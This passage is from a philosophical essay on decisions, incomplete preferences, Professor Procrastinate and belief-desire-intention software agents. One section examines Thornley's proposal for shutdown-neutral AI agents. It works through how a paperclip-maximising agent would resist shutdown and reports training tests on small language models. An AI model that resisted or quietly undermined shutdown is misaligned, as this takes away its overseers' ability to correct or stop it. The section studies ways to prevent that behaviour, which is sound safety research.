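A third example is closer to the student's case. Someone is choosing between holidays in Melbourne and Tasmania, and neither is better. He has sufficient reason to go to either and a decisive reason not to go to both. He decides on Tasmania. Cullity argues that as long as this decision will take effect unless he changes it, he no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, or even to accept a free map of it. The decision does this by making Melbourne's attractions insufficient, not by adding a reason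 to go to Tasmania.

This explains why the student shouldn't buy a ticket abroad while he still intends to stay, but not obviously why he shouldn't change his mind. The argument relies on the decisive reason against doing both, and a man who cancels his trip to Tasmania and goes to Melbourne instead isn't doing both.

Broome instead treats the connection between deciding and acting as a requirement of coherence. According to Cullity, Broome originally proposed that you ought to see to it that, if you intend an end and believe a means is necessary to it, you intend the means. If the student intends to join the Free French and believes he needs false papers to do so, he must either intend to get the papers or give up his intention to join. This requirement gives him no reason to do one rather than the other, so it avoids bootstrapping.

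The demand also applies to people who have decided badly. Cullity describes someone who decides to go to a concert although he believes he should stay home and prepare for a meeting, and who is then too lazy to book a ticket. His decision was irrational, and so is his failure to carry it out. But the student doesn't make this second mistake, because whenever he changes course, he drops his old intention and takes the means to his new one.

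Broome's requirement, as Cullity states it, therefore can't explain what is wrong with the round trip. Bratman can explain it without claiming that a decision creates a reason by itself. If the student wants to govern his own life over time, sticking to his decision to stay is one way to do that. This fits Cullity's conclusion that a decision can be a reason for an action only if there is some further reason to do what one has decided. A student who doesn't care about governing his life over time gets no reason to stay from Bratman's explanation.

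### A rule for remembering what one has turned down

Even that student can avoid the loss by never settling for an option he ranks below one he has already turned down. He may leave home, since he hasn't turned down anything better than B. The rule then forbids him to return, because he would be settling for A-minus after turning down A. He ends up with B, which he doesn't consider worse than A. His preferences are still incomplete, since the rule doesn't rank B against A. The rule is also more lenient than Bratman's account, because it lets the student change his mind once and forbids only the return, which would leave him worse off than if he had stayed.

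Remembering the options the student has turned down isn't enough when switching would lead to an improvement. Suppose he knows that if he joins the Free French, they will soon offer to send him home with a small pension for his mother, which gives him A-plus. If he never leaves, he ends with A when he could have had A-plus, even though he has not turned down anything better than A. To avoid this, he has to compare whole sequences of choices in advance. Going and coming back with the pension gives him 11 and 0, while staying gives him 10 and 0, so he should reject staying. He may then either fight on or come home with the pension.

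Thornley argues that an artificial agent with incomplete preferences needn't complete them to avoid money pumps. It can instead use resolute choice, making a plan and sticking to it. Against this, he reports Gustafsson's premise that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on the past. The rule about options one has turned down violates that premise. Suppose two soldiers can each fight on or go home poorer, but only one of them could have stayed comfortably at home. The rule forbids only that soldier to return, although both now face the same options. Thornley thinks engineers need only build an agent that can keep to a plan, without settling whether such behaviour is irrational.

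### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Thornley wants artificial agents to have incomplete preferences so that they won't resist being shut down. An agent with complete preferences will nearly always prefer either to keep running or to stop. Even if it found a short run and a long run equally good, any slight improvement to the long run would give it a motive to prevent shutdown. He therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. He calls runs "trajectories" and this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). He imagines a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it satisfies POST, it prefers a two-hour run with ten paperclips to one with nine, but it has no preference between any two-hour run and any three-hour run.

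Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent has no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. It would be alarming if the agent chose at random whether to resist shutdown. He answers that real choices only make different run lengths more or less likely. Suppose the paperclip agent can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources on resisting it:

| | One-step run | Two-step run |
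|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown, because it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it resists. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips whether the run is short (1 against 0) or long (3 against 2), so the agent allows it. Thornley compares the agent to a customer whose ice cream flavour is decided by spinning a wheel, and who won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel if she has no preference among the flavours.

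With some further assumptions, the agent adds up the values for each run length and ignores how likely each length is. Allowing shutdown then scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. Thornley expects every realistic option to leave some chance of every run length, so he says the agent's preferences will be complete once the agent is in use. The incompleteness is meant to produce an agent that acts as if it couldn't affect when it is shut down.

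Thornley admits some exceptions. The agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. It might also treat surviving after resisting as evidence of its own power, and so expect 10 paperclips from the longer run instead of 2. Resisting would then no longer be worse for every run length. Thornley predicts that such an agent would put very few resources into resisting and therefore rarely succeed.

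### Training and testing

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same run length. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and its reward for a run is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the value of the coins it collects, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has made two short runs. A third short run multiplies its reward by 0.9¹ = 0.9, while a long run multiplies it by 0.9⁻¹ ≈ 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't deliberately alternate. It does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting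 as much as it can.

That study used very simple agents in a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, each with a button that delayed shutdown. With two different training algorithms, the agents collected 74 and 75 per cent of the coin value available for the run length they chose, which was 11 and 18 per cent better than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Their choices between the two run lengths scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a measure of randomness where 1 is an even split.

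A revised version, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, the models answered 500 prompts of a new kind. Each included an option that made a later shutdown more likely, which raised the expected score but lowered the score for every run length. The average probability of choosing this option fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 afterwards for Qwen, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama. It had been the most likely answer on 59 per cent of prompts for Qwen and 53 per cent for Llama; after training, these figures were 1 per cent and zero.

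A fully neutral agent would never choose that option, so the training only partly worked. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when doing so required no sacrifice or improved its score for every run length, so it may have learned to avoid a type of answer rather than to avoid making sacrifices for delay. And picking a lettered option in a described scenario is very different from having real means to resist shutdown.

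### What neutrality costs

The main objection is that neutral agents give up too much. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the loss a "safety tax". He describes a grid in which a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. If the agent can collect one coin in the short run and two in the long one, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral one would average 50.5. Both agents get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

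Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who doesn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley replies to a similar comparison that this reasoning fails only for someone who cares which outcome he gets. The taxpayer would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail, but the neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. So the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, though its owner still doesn't get the other 49.5 coins they wanted.

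The agent can still plan ahead. In another of Thornley's examples, it can add $1 to its user's account now, or invest and add $3 at the next step if it is still running. Adding the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. But it won't pay anything just to keep itself running, even if its user would gladly cover the cost.

Whether this training is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad argues that Thornley's earlier theorem about shutdown describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. A request can change that preference, since it is evidence that carrying on may do serious harm. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat something he has found on a walk but drops it when asked. Thornley intends his proposal as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both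 to make an agent want what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. A request to stop might well persuade an agent that cares about people, but the paperclip agent would learn only that someone was about to interrupt its work.

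## Professor Procrastinate, who expects not to do the work

Unlike Sartre's student, who could carry out either option but couldn't rank them, Professor Procrastinate easily ranks his options but expects not to carry out the best one. In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) imagine that an editor invites him to review a book. He is the right person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would never write it, and only his own habit of delay would stop him. The book would then go unreviewed, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less suitable will review it.

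### Could and would

Actualists say that the professor should decline, because the outcome would be better if he declined than if he accepted. Possibilists say that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 paper by Holly Goldman and stresses that the two sides can agree about what the professor is able to do. They disagree about whether his predictable failure affects what he ought to do.

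Christopher Woodard describes a nervous flyer for whom it would be best to buy a plane ticket and take the flight, but who would refuse to board if she bought the ticket. Possibilism seems wrong about this case. Woodard finds it hard to believe that the fact that she would refuse to board is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. Possibilists reply that she ought to buy the ticket and board, but that if she isn't going to board, she ought to keep her money. They can give the professor the same two-part answer.

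Actualism seems to let people escape obligations by having a bad character. In an extreme example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Under actualism, he ought to kill one today. But possibilism can also be too lenient. It permits Apathetic Andy to spend tonight playing video games, because he could still give money to charity tomorrow. In fact, he will give the money only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which bores him.

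Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think that whether the professor ought to decline depends on which options he is comparing. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them separating the question of which options to compare from the question of how to evaluate each one. If he compares accepting with declining, he ought to decline. If he compares whole courses of action, he ought to accept and then write. He can't do both, which seems to refute their view. They reply, in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) also quotes, that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write after accepting, so it would no longer be true that he ought to decline.

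This reply commits Jackson and Pargetter to saying that the professor ought to accept and write, but denying that he ought to accept, which conflicts with what most people assume, that anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. The professor also has to answer the editor yes or no, and he may complain that he can't tell from the theory which of his obligations should guide his answer.

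A sophisticated chooser, who plans around what she predicts she will do, reasons much as an actualist does. A resolute chooser would accept the invitation and write the review, as possibilists recommend. But she accepts because she will write it. The professor lacks her resolve, so can't get the same result just by accepting.

### When the expectation changes the odds

Jackson and Pargetter assume that there is a fact about what the professor would do if he accepted. Some philosophers think that free choice requires an open future, in which there may be no such fact, and *Probabilism* offers a solution to the dispute that accommodates their view. The professor could in any case reason about chances. Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, accepting and not writing is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. If p is the chance that he writes after accepting, the expected utility of accepting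 is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is greater than 0 only if p is greater than one half.

The chance p that he writes the review may depend on what he expects of himself, though the calculation so far has treated it as independent of him, like the chance of rain. If he expects to write the review, he will keep a week free and start reading when the book arrives. If he expects not to, he will leave the parcel unopened. If p is 0.8 when he expects to write and 0.2 when he doesn't, accepting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 in the first case and 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 in the second. Either expectation would have a 0.8 chance of being correct.

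His record gives him direct evidence about the 0.8 only if it includes reviews he sincerely expected to write. Suppose he has written one in five of the reviews he accepted. If he expected to fail each time, that is exactly the record these figures predict, and he can't learn from it what would have happened if he had expected to succeed.

It also matters how his confidence affects his behaviour. Suppose that p is 0.8 whenever he thinks he is more likely than not to write, and 0.2 whenever he thinks the opposite. He can then be either 80 or 20 per cent confident of writing and be exactly right. Suppose instead that p rises steadily with his confidence c, so that p = 0.2 + 0.6c. If he starts out certain that he will write, the chance is 0.8. If he lowers his confidence to 0.8 to match, the chance falls to 0.68, and if he lowers it again, the chance falls to 0.608. If he keeps correcting his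 confidence in this way, it falls towards 0.5, the only level at which it matches the chance. Accepting is then worth 20 × 0.5 − 10 = 0, the same as declining. The rest of the discussion assumes the first, more favourable version, in which he has two accurate expectations to choose from.

The professor doesn't have to ignore anything he knows, because his evidence would support whichever expectation he adopted. In this he differs from Kavka's woman, who couldn't believe that it was raining on a dry day, even for a million dollars.

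### The angry squash player

On Smith's account, the professor's ideal self is an adviser rather than a model to copy. In *Internal Reasons*, Smith (1995) illustrates the difference with a man who has just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he wouldn't be angry, and he would walk across the court and shake hands. But if he walked over while furious, he might well hit his opponent. So he has reason to smile politely and leave as soon as he can, although his fully rational self would have no need to.

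Under the example model of reasons, people should do what their ideal selves would do. The angry man should therefore cross the court, and the professor should accept the review, since an ideal professor doesn't procrastinate. Under the advice model, which Smith prefers, people should do what their ideal selves would want them to do given their actual faults. The angry man should therefore go home, and it seems the professor should decline, since an adviser who knew he would never write the review would want the editor to ask someone else.

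Smith's adviser therefore sounds like an actualist, but the case is less simple than the squash player's. The squash player may lose control once he is within reach of his opponent, whereas the professor would be in control on every day that he didn't write. His adviser would rank accepting and writing first, declining second, and accepting and doing nothing last. So the professor should accept and write if he is asking which whole course of action to follow, but decline if he is asking what to tell the editor, given that he won't write. Jackson and Pargetter give the same two answers, and the idea of an ideal adviser doesn't by itself settle which question he should be asking.

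Possibilists can reply that what we should advise someone to do may differ from what he ought to do. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. Hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, so we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. Similarly, a friend might be right to tell the professor to decline even though he ought to accept. Smith can't use this reply, because on his account an ideal self's desires, not its words, determine what someone has reason to do. The child's ideal self wants him to turn right, even if it would be useful to tell him to turn left. If the professor's ideal self wants him to decline, he has most reason to decline.

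The adviser's verdict changes if the professor can change what he expects. He then has subjective reason to expect to write the review and to accept, because doing both is worth 6 and declining is worth 0. If he can't change his expectation, he should decline. A fully informed adviser might know that this review would be among the one in five he fails to write despite expecting to, and would then want him to decline. But the professor can't know that when he answers the editor.

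The professor's adviser would also count misery, as the pianist's adviser did. If the misery of writing the review counted as −12, even finishing it would leave the professor with 10 − 12 = −2, and his adviser would want him to decline however confident he was of finishing.

### What he may plan

If the professor believes he won't write the review, Bratman's consistency norm rules out planning to write it, because the plan fails in every situation where the belief is true. He could consistently plan to accept the review and not write it, but that would serve none of his ends. As long as he keeps the belief, the sensible plan is to decline.

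If he only doubts that he will do the work, the norm is less restrictive. Someone can plan to do something without being sure he will do it, as people often do when they plan to give up smoking. A professor who puts his chances at one in five, but doesn't believe that he will fail, can therefore plan to write without being inconsistent. Accepting would still be a bad bet at those odds, but the norm requires only that his plans be consistent with his beliefs. It doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking.

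Planning to write could make the professor more likely to do it, since a person who has settled on doing something usually starts to expect it and to arrange other things around it. But if he firmly believes that he will fail, he can't rationally form the plan until he gives up that belief. He can still plan things that he believes he will do, such as asking the editor for an early deadline or arranging to show a colleague a draft on Friday. Once he has done so, he may have good grounds for doubting that he will fail, and then he can plan to write.

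Some philosophers take a middle position between actualism and possibilism, considering only what a person's present intentions can secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these views securitist. In one version of the story, the professor would fail to write only because, in accepting, he would decide to make a false promise. If he decided instead to accept and write, he would do both. Securitists say he ought to do both, since he can change his bad intention now. In another version, no intention he formed today would last until he had to start writing. Securitists then say he should decline, just as they would say he shouldn't rely on an unreliable colleague.

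Douglas Portmore adds that a person must be able to secure the action without having attitudes they ought not to have. Suppose a man can make sure at two o'clock that he will eat a healthy dinner at six, but only by believing, irrationally, that his life depends on it. Portmore says the man has no obligation at two o'clock to eat the healthy dinner. The professor's hopeful belief seems more reasonable than the dieter's, because it would probably turn out true and the professor would have evidence for it. But strictly, an 80 per cent chance of writing the review doesn't secure it.

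Securitism fits the planning account fairly well, since both concern how far a present commitment can shape later conduct. But critics object that securitism still excuses people whose intentions are ineffective because of their own vices. Bratman's norms don't face quite the same objection, because they aren't meant to settle what the professor owes the editor. They allow him to decline, or to accept if he can honestly plan to do the work.

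### Which expectation makes more sense

Velleman treats an intention as a belief that helps to make itself true, so the professor's choice between two such beliefs is a natural test of his account. *Moving Stories* (Ward 2019) reports Velleman's example of Gilbert, a robot that keeps up a running commentary on its activities. After Gilbert announces that it will go to the supply closet for batteries, its memory of the announcement can be enough to make it run its routine for going there instead of one for saving energy. In the same way, telling himself that he will write the review could be enough to get the professor to write it.

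Professor Procrastinate can't choose between the expectations by aiming to believe what is true, since each comes true four times out of five. Velleman therefore has to rely on the aim of making sense to settle which one he adopts. In his replies to Clark and colleagues, Velleman explains that an agent choosing between several actions aims to do whichever makes the most sense.

If the professor expects not to write the review, he can easily explain declining: he knows his habits and doesn't want to let the editor down. If he expects to write it, he can explain accepting by his interest in the book. But if he accepts, one time in five he will fail to write the review he expected to write, and he may well wonder what went wrong. Declining avoids the risk of that puzzlement. If he cared only about avoiding it, he should turn down every project he might fail to finish.

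Velleman can resist this conclusion because he doesn't think self-understanding is anyone's only end. If the professor badly wants to review this book and knows that expecting to write would probably be enough to make him do it, he would find it hard to explain declining. If he only mildly likes the idea and has been turning down reviews for years, declining would make sense. The payoffs affect Velleman's verdict only through the strength of the professor's motives, whereas Smith's adviser compares 6 with 0 directly.

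Velleman allows people to cultivate a false belief that they are brave if it will make them brave, and he counts this as authentic because the belief and the facts end up matching. Tamar Schapiro, one of his critics in the same symposium, asks why we shouldn't say instead that such a person gives up some authenticity now to have more of it later. The professor can avoid this problem by telling himself "I will write this review," which is about the future and will probably be true if he adopts it, rather than "I am a hard-working person," which is false today.

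Velleman also explains weakness of will as a habit of hopeful thinking that has stopped working. People get used to believing things about themselves slightly before they are true and relying on those beliefs to become true, and they can fail to notice when this stops happening. If the professor has told himself fifty times that he would write a review and has written ten, his expectations are not having the effect assumed here. His p is about 0.2 even when he is hopeful, so he should decline.

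Velleman thinks people tend to live up to their ideas of themselves, and he points to decades of work in social psychology. Researchers have found that people come to believe things they were induced to say and show emotions they were induced to attribute to themselves. These findings are evidence for the tendency, but they don't establish that it is strong enough to make a habitual procrastinator write a long review.

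### Vices that make sense

A professor who stops trying to reform may understand himself very well. Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, argues that some people with vices would not make more sense to themselves or to others if they reformed, and that someone can make more sense by getting worse. Suppose the professor feels guilty about his unwritten reviews and occasionally finishes one in a panic. If he stopped caring about editors and authors, his behaviour would be easier to explain, because his conscience would no longer sometimes override his laziness. If reasons indicate what would make sense, he seems to have a reason to become callous.

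Velleman argues that a lazy person whose laziness frustrates her ambitions will make more sense if she overcomes it. Rees replies that this assumes she can't make just as much sense by giving up the ambitions. The professor could stop thinking of himself as someone who contributes to his field, and then not doing the work would no longer conflict with how he sees himself.

Velleman could say that predicting a vice is different from understanding it. Schapiro describes sitting down to grade a stack of papers and finding an hour later that she has only answered emails and shopped online. She might say "I don't know what I've been doing!" even if she could have predicted the lapse, and Velleman welcomes this as a description of the failure he has in mind. The procrastinator may be as baffled by his own delays. This reply works for people who are divided about their vices, but not for someone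 who cheerfully prefers shopping to grading, since he knows what he has been doing and why.

Another possible reply appeals to the influence of other people. Velleman compares a society to a troupe of improvising actors, in which what makes sense for each person depends on what the others do. He expects their shared ways of living to become more moral in the very long run. A professor who never delivers fits poorly into a community that depends on reviews, and his colleagues' complaints may make his own conduct harder for him to accept. But Rees's objection also applies to how a person appears to others, since academics easily recognise the colleague who never delivers. And moral improvement that takes generations gives this professor little reason to change this year.

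Velleman's later work adds the idea that people understand their lives partly as stories. Ward explains that such a story makes events intelligible by arousing emotions and then resolving them. Velleman uses this to explain why people persist with projects after the drawbacks have begun to outweigh the benefits. A doctoral student who drops out halfway doesn't even get the resolution of disappointment, and part of his life is left without a point. The professor would face the same problem if he gave up his scholarly ambitions, whereas finishing a review after years of failure would give those years a satisfying ending.

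This reply shows that reform can make sense even when it is out of character, but a steady decline into idleness is also a familiar story. Ward adds that Velleman came to put psychological explanation ahead of narrative. If so, the tidy explanation of the callous professor should outweigh the appeal of a late recovery. Ward would put narrative first, but even then Velleman would need some reason to prefer stories that end well.

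Rees also objects to the claim that all action aims at making sense. She argues that people can deliberately act in ways that fit neither their own idea of themselves nor anyone else's. Velleman could answer that such a person understands what she is doing, perhaps as an attempt to surprise everybody. But if that is enough to make an action intelligible, it is hard to see which actions the standard would exclude.

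Velleman could also accept that a contented procrastinator has no reason to reform. Smith's later theory implies otherwise, at least where other people depend on the work. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, the professor's comments on a paper would help a student get a first-rate job. Smith's ideal agent would want to help her, so his account gives the professor reason to become someone who writes the comments. Velleman's may give him reason to stay as he is. This resembles the conflict over Mary's life jacket and depends on the same disputed argument that ideal agents care about others. The conflict needn't affect how the professor answers the student today. If he isn't going to read the paper, he can have reason on both accounts to say no, so that she can ask someone else.

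## Software agents that commit to plans

Bratman helped turn the planning account into a design that engineers could build. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988) describes an artificial agent whose plans reduce how much thinking it has to do.

They wanted to combine two kinds of reasoning that different fields had studied separately. Researchers in artificial intelligence had written programs that searched for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, but most assumed that the world would not change during the search. Decision theorists had explained how to choose among options, but they took the list of options as given and ignored the time it takes to calculate expected utilities. A robot has to find options and weigh them while the world changes. By the time it has worked out the best route to a parcel, someone may have moved the parcel.

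The belief-desire-intention model is a software architecture that stores intentions separately from beliefs and goals and uses the intentions to constrain later deliberation. The psychological words stand for data. A belief is a stored record of how things are, a desire is a record of something the agent is meant to achieve, and an intention is part of a plan the agent has adopted. The agent also has a library of recipes, such as ways of getting a book. A recipe records only what would work, and it becomes a plan when the agent adopts it.

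The plans a software agent adopts settle some questions and leave details open, much as people's plans do. An agent that plans to spend all its cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book, as long as it hasn't already decided to pay for it in cash.

### One cycle of a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital robot intends to deliver blood samples to the laboratory by three o'clock but hasn't finished planning its route. It begins a cycle by reading its sensors and messages and updating its beliefs. It now believes that the main lift has broken down and that a nurse on another floor wants a blanket.

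Two components then propose options. The means-end reasoner looks for ways to complete existing plans and proposes taking the goods lift or the ramp. The opportunity analyser responds to changes that may be unrelated to those plans and proposes fetching the blanket.

A compatibility filter checks these options against the robot's intentions. Both routes would get the samples to the laboratory on time, so they pass. Fetching the blanket would make the robot late, so the filter blocks it. The filter must be faster than full deliberation to be useful, so it might check only whether two activities clash in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that a quick filter may be "leaky", letting through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged", blocking some that don't.

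With only this filter, the robot would stick to its plans too rigidly, so a filter override runs alongside it and checks for events important enough to justify reconsidering a plan. If the message had said that a patient had collapsed and needed a defibrillator, the override would have made the robot weigh that errand against the delivery, though it might still have chosen the delivery. The blanket doesn't trigger the override, so the robot doesn't consider it further. It compares the goods lift with the ramp, adds the better one to its plan, takes the next step and begins a new cycle.

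Schut and Wooldridge use a slightly different order in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*. Their agent updates its beliefs and then decides whether to reconsider. If it does, it generates new options and chooses among them. Otherwise, it carries out the next action in its current plan.

In either version, the designer must decide how easily the agent should reopen its plans. A robot that reconsiders at every message gets little use from its plans, while one that almost never reconsiders will carry routine samples past a patient on the floor. Reconsidering whenever it would change the plan would also be a mistake. In Bratman's example, someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than he expected. Suppose the concert would now be better by 10, but reconsidering would use up 15 in time and trouble, because he would have to find out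 about seats and rearrange his evening. He should go to the theatre, even though he would have switched if he had reconsidered. If the concert were better by 40, reconsidering would be worthwhile.

### Intention in logic

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque used logic to define intention as choice with commitment. In their theory, an agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to be true later, believes it isn't true yet, and will keep the goal until it believes either that the thing has come true or that it never will. An intention is, roughly, a persistent goal of doing something oneself. Under this definition, a robot that intends to deliver samples can't drop the delivery just because a patient has collapsed, whereas the 1988 architecture would let it. They also defined a weaker form of commitment, which the agent may give up when its reason for the goal disappears, for example if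 a doctor cancels the blood test.

Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions as an agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) explain in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* that Rao and Georgeff's logic defines each precisely in terms of time and possible worlds. In such a logic, the robot believes that the goods lift works if it works in every world compatible with the robot's information. The robot intends to reach the laboratory if it does so in every world compatible with its intentions. Cohen and Levesque built intention out of beliefs and goals, but Rao and Georgeff treated it as no less basic than either, which is closer to Bratman's view that intentions are not a combination of desires and beliefs.

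Working software used a much simpler version. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) traces Rao's practical model to an earlier program, the Procedural Reasoning System. The practical model stored beliefs only as simple facts about the current state of the world. The robot could record that the main lift was broken, but not that either the main lift or the goods lift was broken.

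### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

In the early 1990s, researchers began to test how much commitment helps, using a simulated world called the Tileworld. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and carrying tiles to holes, and scores points for the holes it fills. Holes appear and disappear as it works, so it may be halfway to one hole when a better one appears nearby.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that differed in how often they reconsidered their plans. Researchers came to call the extremes "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, and "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. According to Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Kinny and Georgeff showed that committing to existing goals was a useful strategy.

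Pollack then repeated the test in a more complicated Tileworld. Her agent had to monitor its fuel, could build stockpiles of tiles, and scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. She tried 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times for 80,000 simulation ticks, for a total of 7,854 runs. Her most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while her least committed agent considered every change it noticed.

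The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change, though Pollack says the difference was not enormous. The advantage was clearer at some rates than at others. The t statistic compares the gap between two averages with the random variation in the scores, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance alone. The statistic was 1.1 in the slowest world, rose to 7.0 at a rate of change of 20, and fell to 0.7 at a rate of 60, the fastest she tried.

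When the world changes slowly, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them all, so commitment saves it little. As the world changes faster, an agent that keeps stopping to think misses more opportunities to act. But when the world changes very fast, both this agent and one that commits to its plans finish so few tasks that passing up a good one is a larger loss, which offsets some of the benefit of the time that commitment saves.

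In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge also varied how long planning took. Their agent scored only by reaching holes on a grid 20 squares wide. They measured its effectiveness as the share of available points it won, over 25 runs of 15,000 steps in each setting. The world's rate of change ranged from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of about 28. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent suffered most, because it made a new plan after every move.

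This result probably also explains why Pollack never found that cautious agents did better than bold ones. Her agents had to spend time reasoning, whereas planning took no time for the cautious agent that overtook the bold one. Commitment helps when reconsidering uses time that the agent could spend acting, so even in a fast-changing world, frequent reconsideration helps only if the agent can do it quickly enough.

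Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. They took the method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated thinking as one more action with a value of its own:

value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent

The agent should deliberate when this value is positive and act when it isn't, which is essentially how the theatregoer should decide whether to think again. In the Tileworld, the adaptive agent estimated the value from distances. It carried on towards its chosen hole if

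d < D / n

where d is the distance to that hole, D is the average distance to a square on the grid, and n is the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If D is 10 and two new holes have probably appeared, D / n is 5. The agent carries on if its hole is 4 steps away and reconsiders if it is 7 steps away.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both others at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also became less committed as planning took longer, although one might expect slow planning to make an agent keep its current plan. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more of the world changes while the agent plans, so its plans go out of date sooner. But the adaptive agent had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers told it in advance how quickly new holes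 would appear.

The Tileworld experiments tested only part of Bratman's case for stable plans, because the agent worked alone and nobody else relied on its plans. In a hospital where nurses arrange their work around a robot's deliveries, commitment could be more useful than the Tileworld scores suggest.

### Whether machines need a different standard

An agent's overall score in the Tileworld measures how well a habit works in the long run, but not whether the agent was right to stick to its plan on an occasion when a better hole had just opened beside it. In 1992, Bratman argued that this difference matters for people, but perhaps not for machines.

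Whether people reconsider a plan usually depends on habit rather than deliberation. Bratman, like Holton, judges these habits by their long-run consequences, and judges a particular decision by whether it comes from a good habit.

This approach risks the "rule-worship" that Bratman wanted to avoid in the toxin puzzle. J. J. C. Smart had made the same charge against a similar approach in ethics. In one example, a man on a desert island makes a promise to a dying person and later sees that breaking it would do the most good. If he keeps promises only because doing so generally has good consequences, it is hard to see why he should keep this one. Bratman avoids the parallel problem by limiting the authority of habits. If it is obvious to someone that she would do better to reconsider, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she should reconsider, whatever her habits are.

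He conjectured that an engineer could do without this limit. The engineer builds into the machine whichever strategy for reconsidering works best overall. The machine follows the strategy without having accepted it for its good consequences, so it doesn't face the conflict that troubles the man on the island. The best strategy might still have the machine reconsider in obvious cases, but only if that improved its results. The best strategy might even be resolute choice. If Kavka's billionaire made his offer to a program and could read its code, a program written to carry out its intentions, including pointless ones, would earn its owner $990,000, while one written to reconsider in the afternoon would earn nothing.

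McClennen had challenged Bratman to accept resolute choice for people too. Bratman agrees that stable intentions help a person coordinate with her later self, and McClennen saw the toxin puzzle as such a coordination problem, since tonight's self benefits if tomorrow's self will drink. Bratman replied that this argument requires habits to have unlimited authority, because by the afternoon it is obvious to the person in the puzzle that she would do better not to drink. McClennen maintains that he never relied on unlimited authority. He had proposed a different view of planning, which also makes Smart's problem less serious and which Bratman's account of intentions doesn't rule out. On that view, people and machines don't need separate standards.

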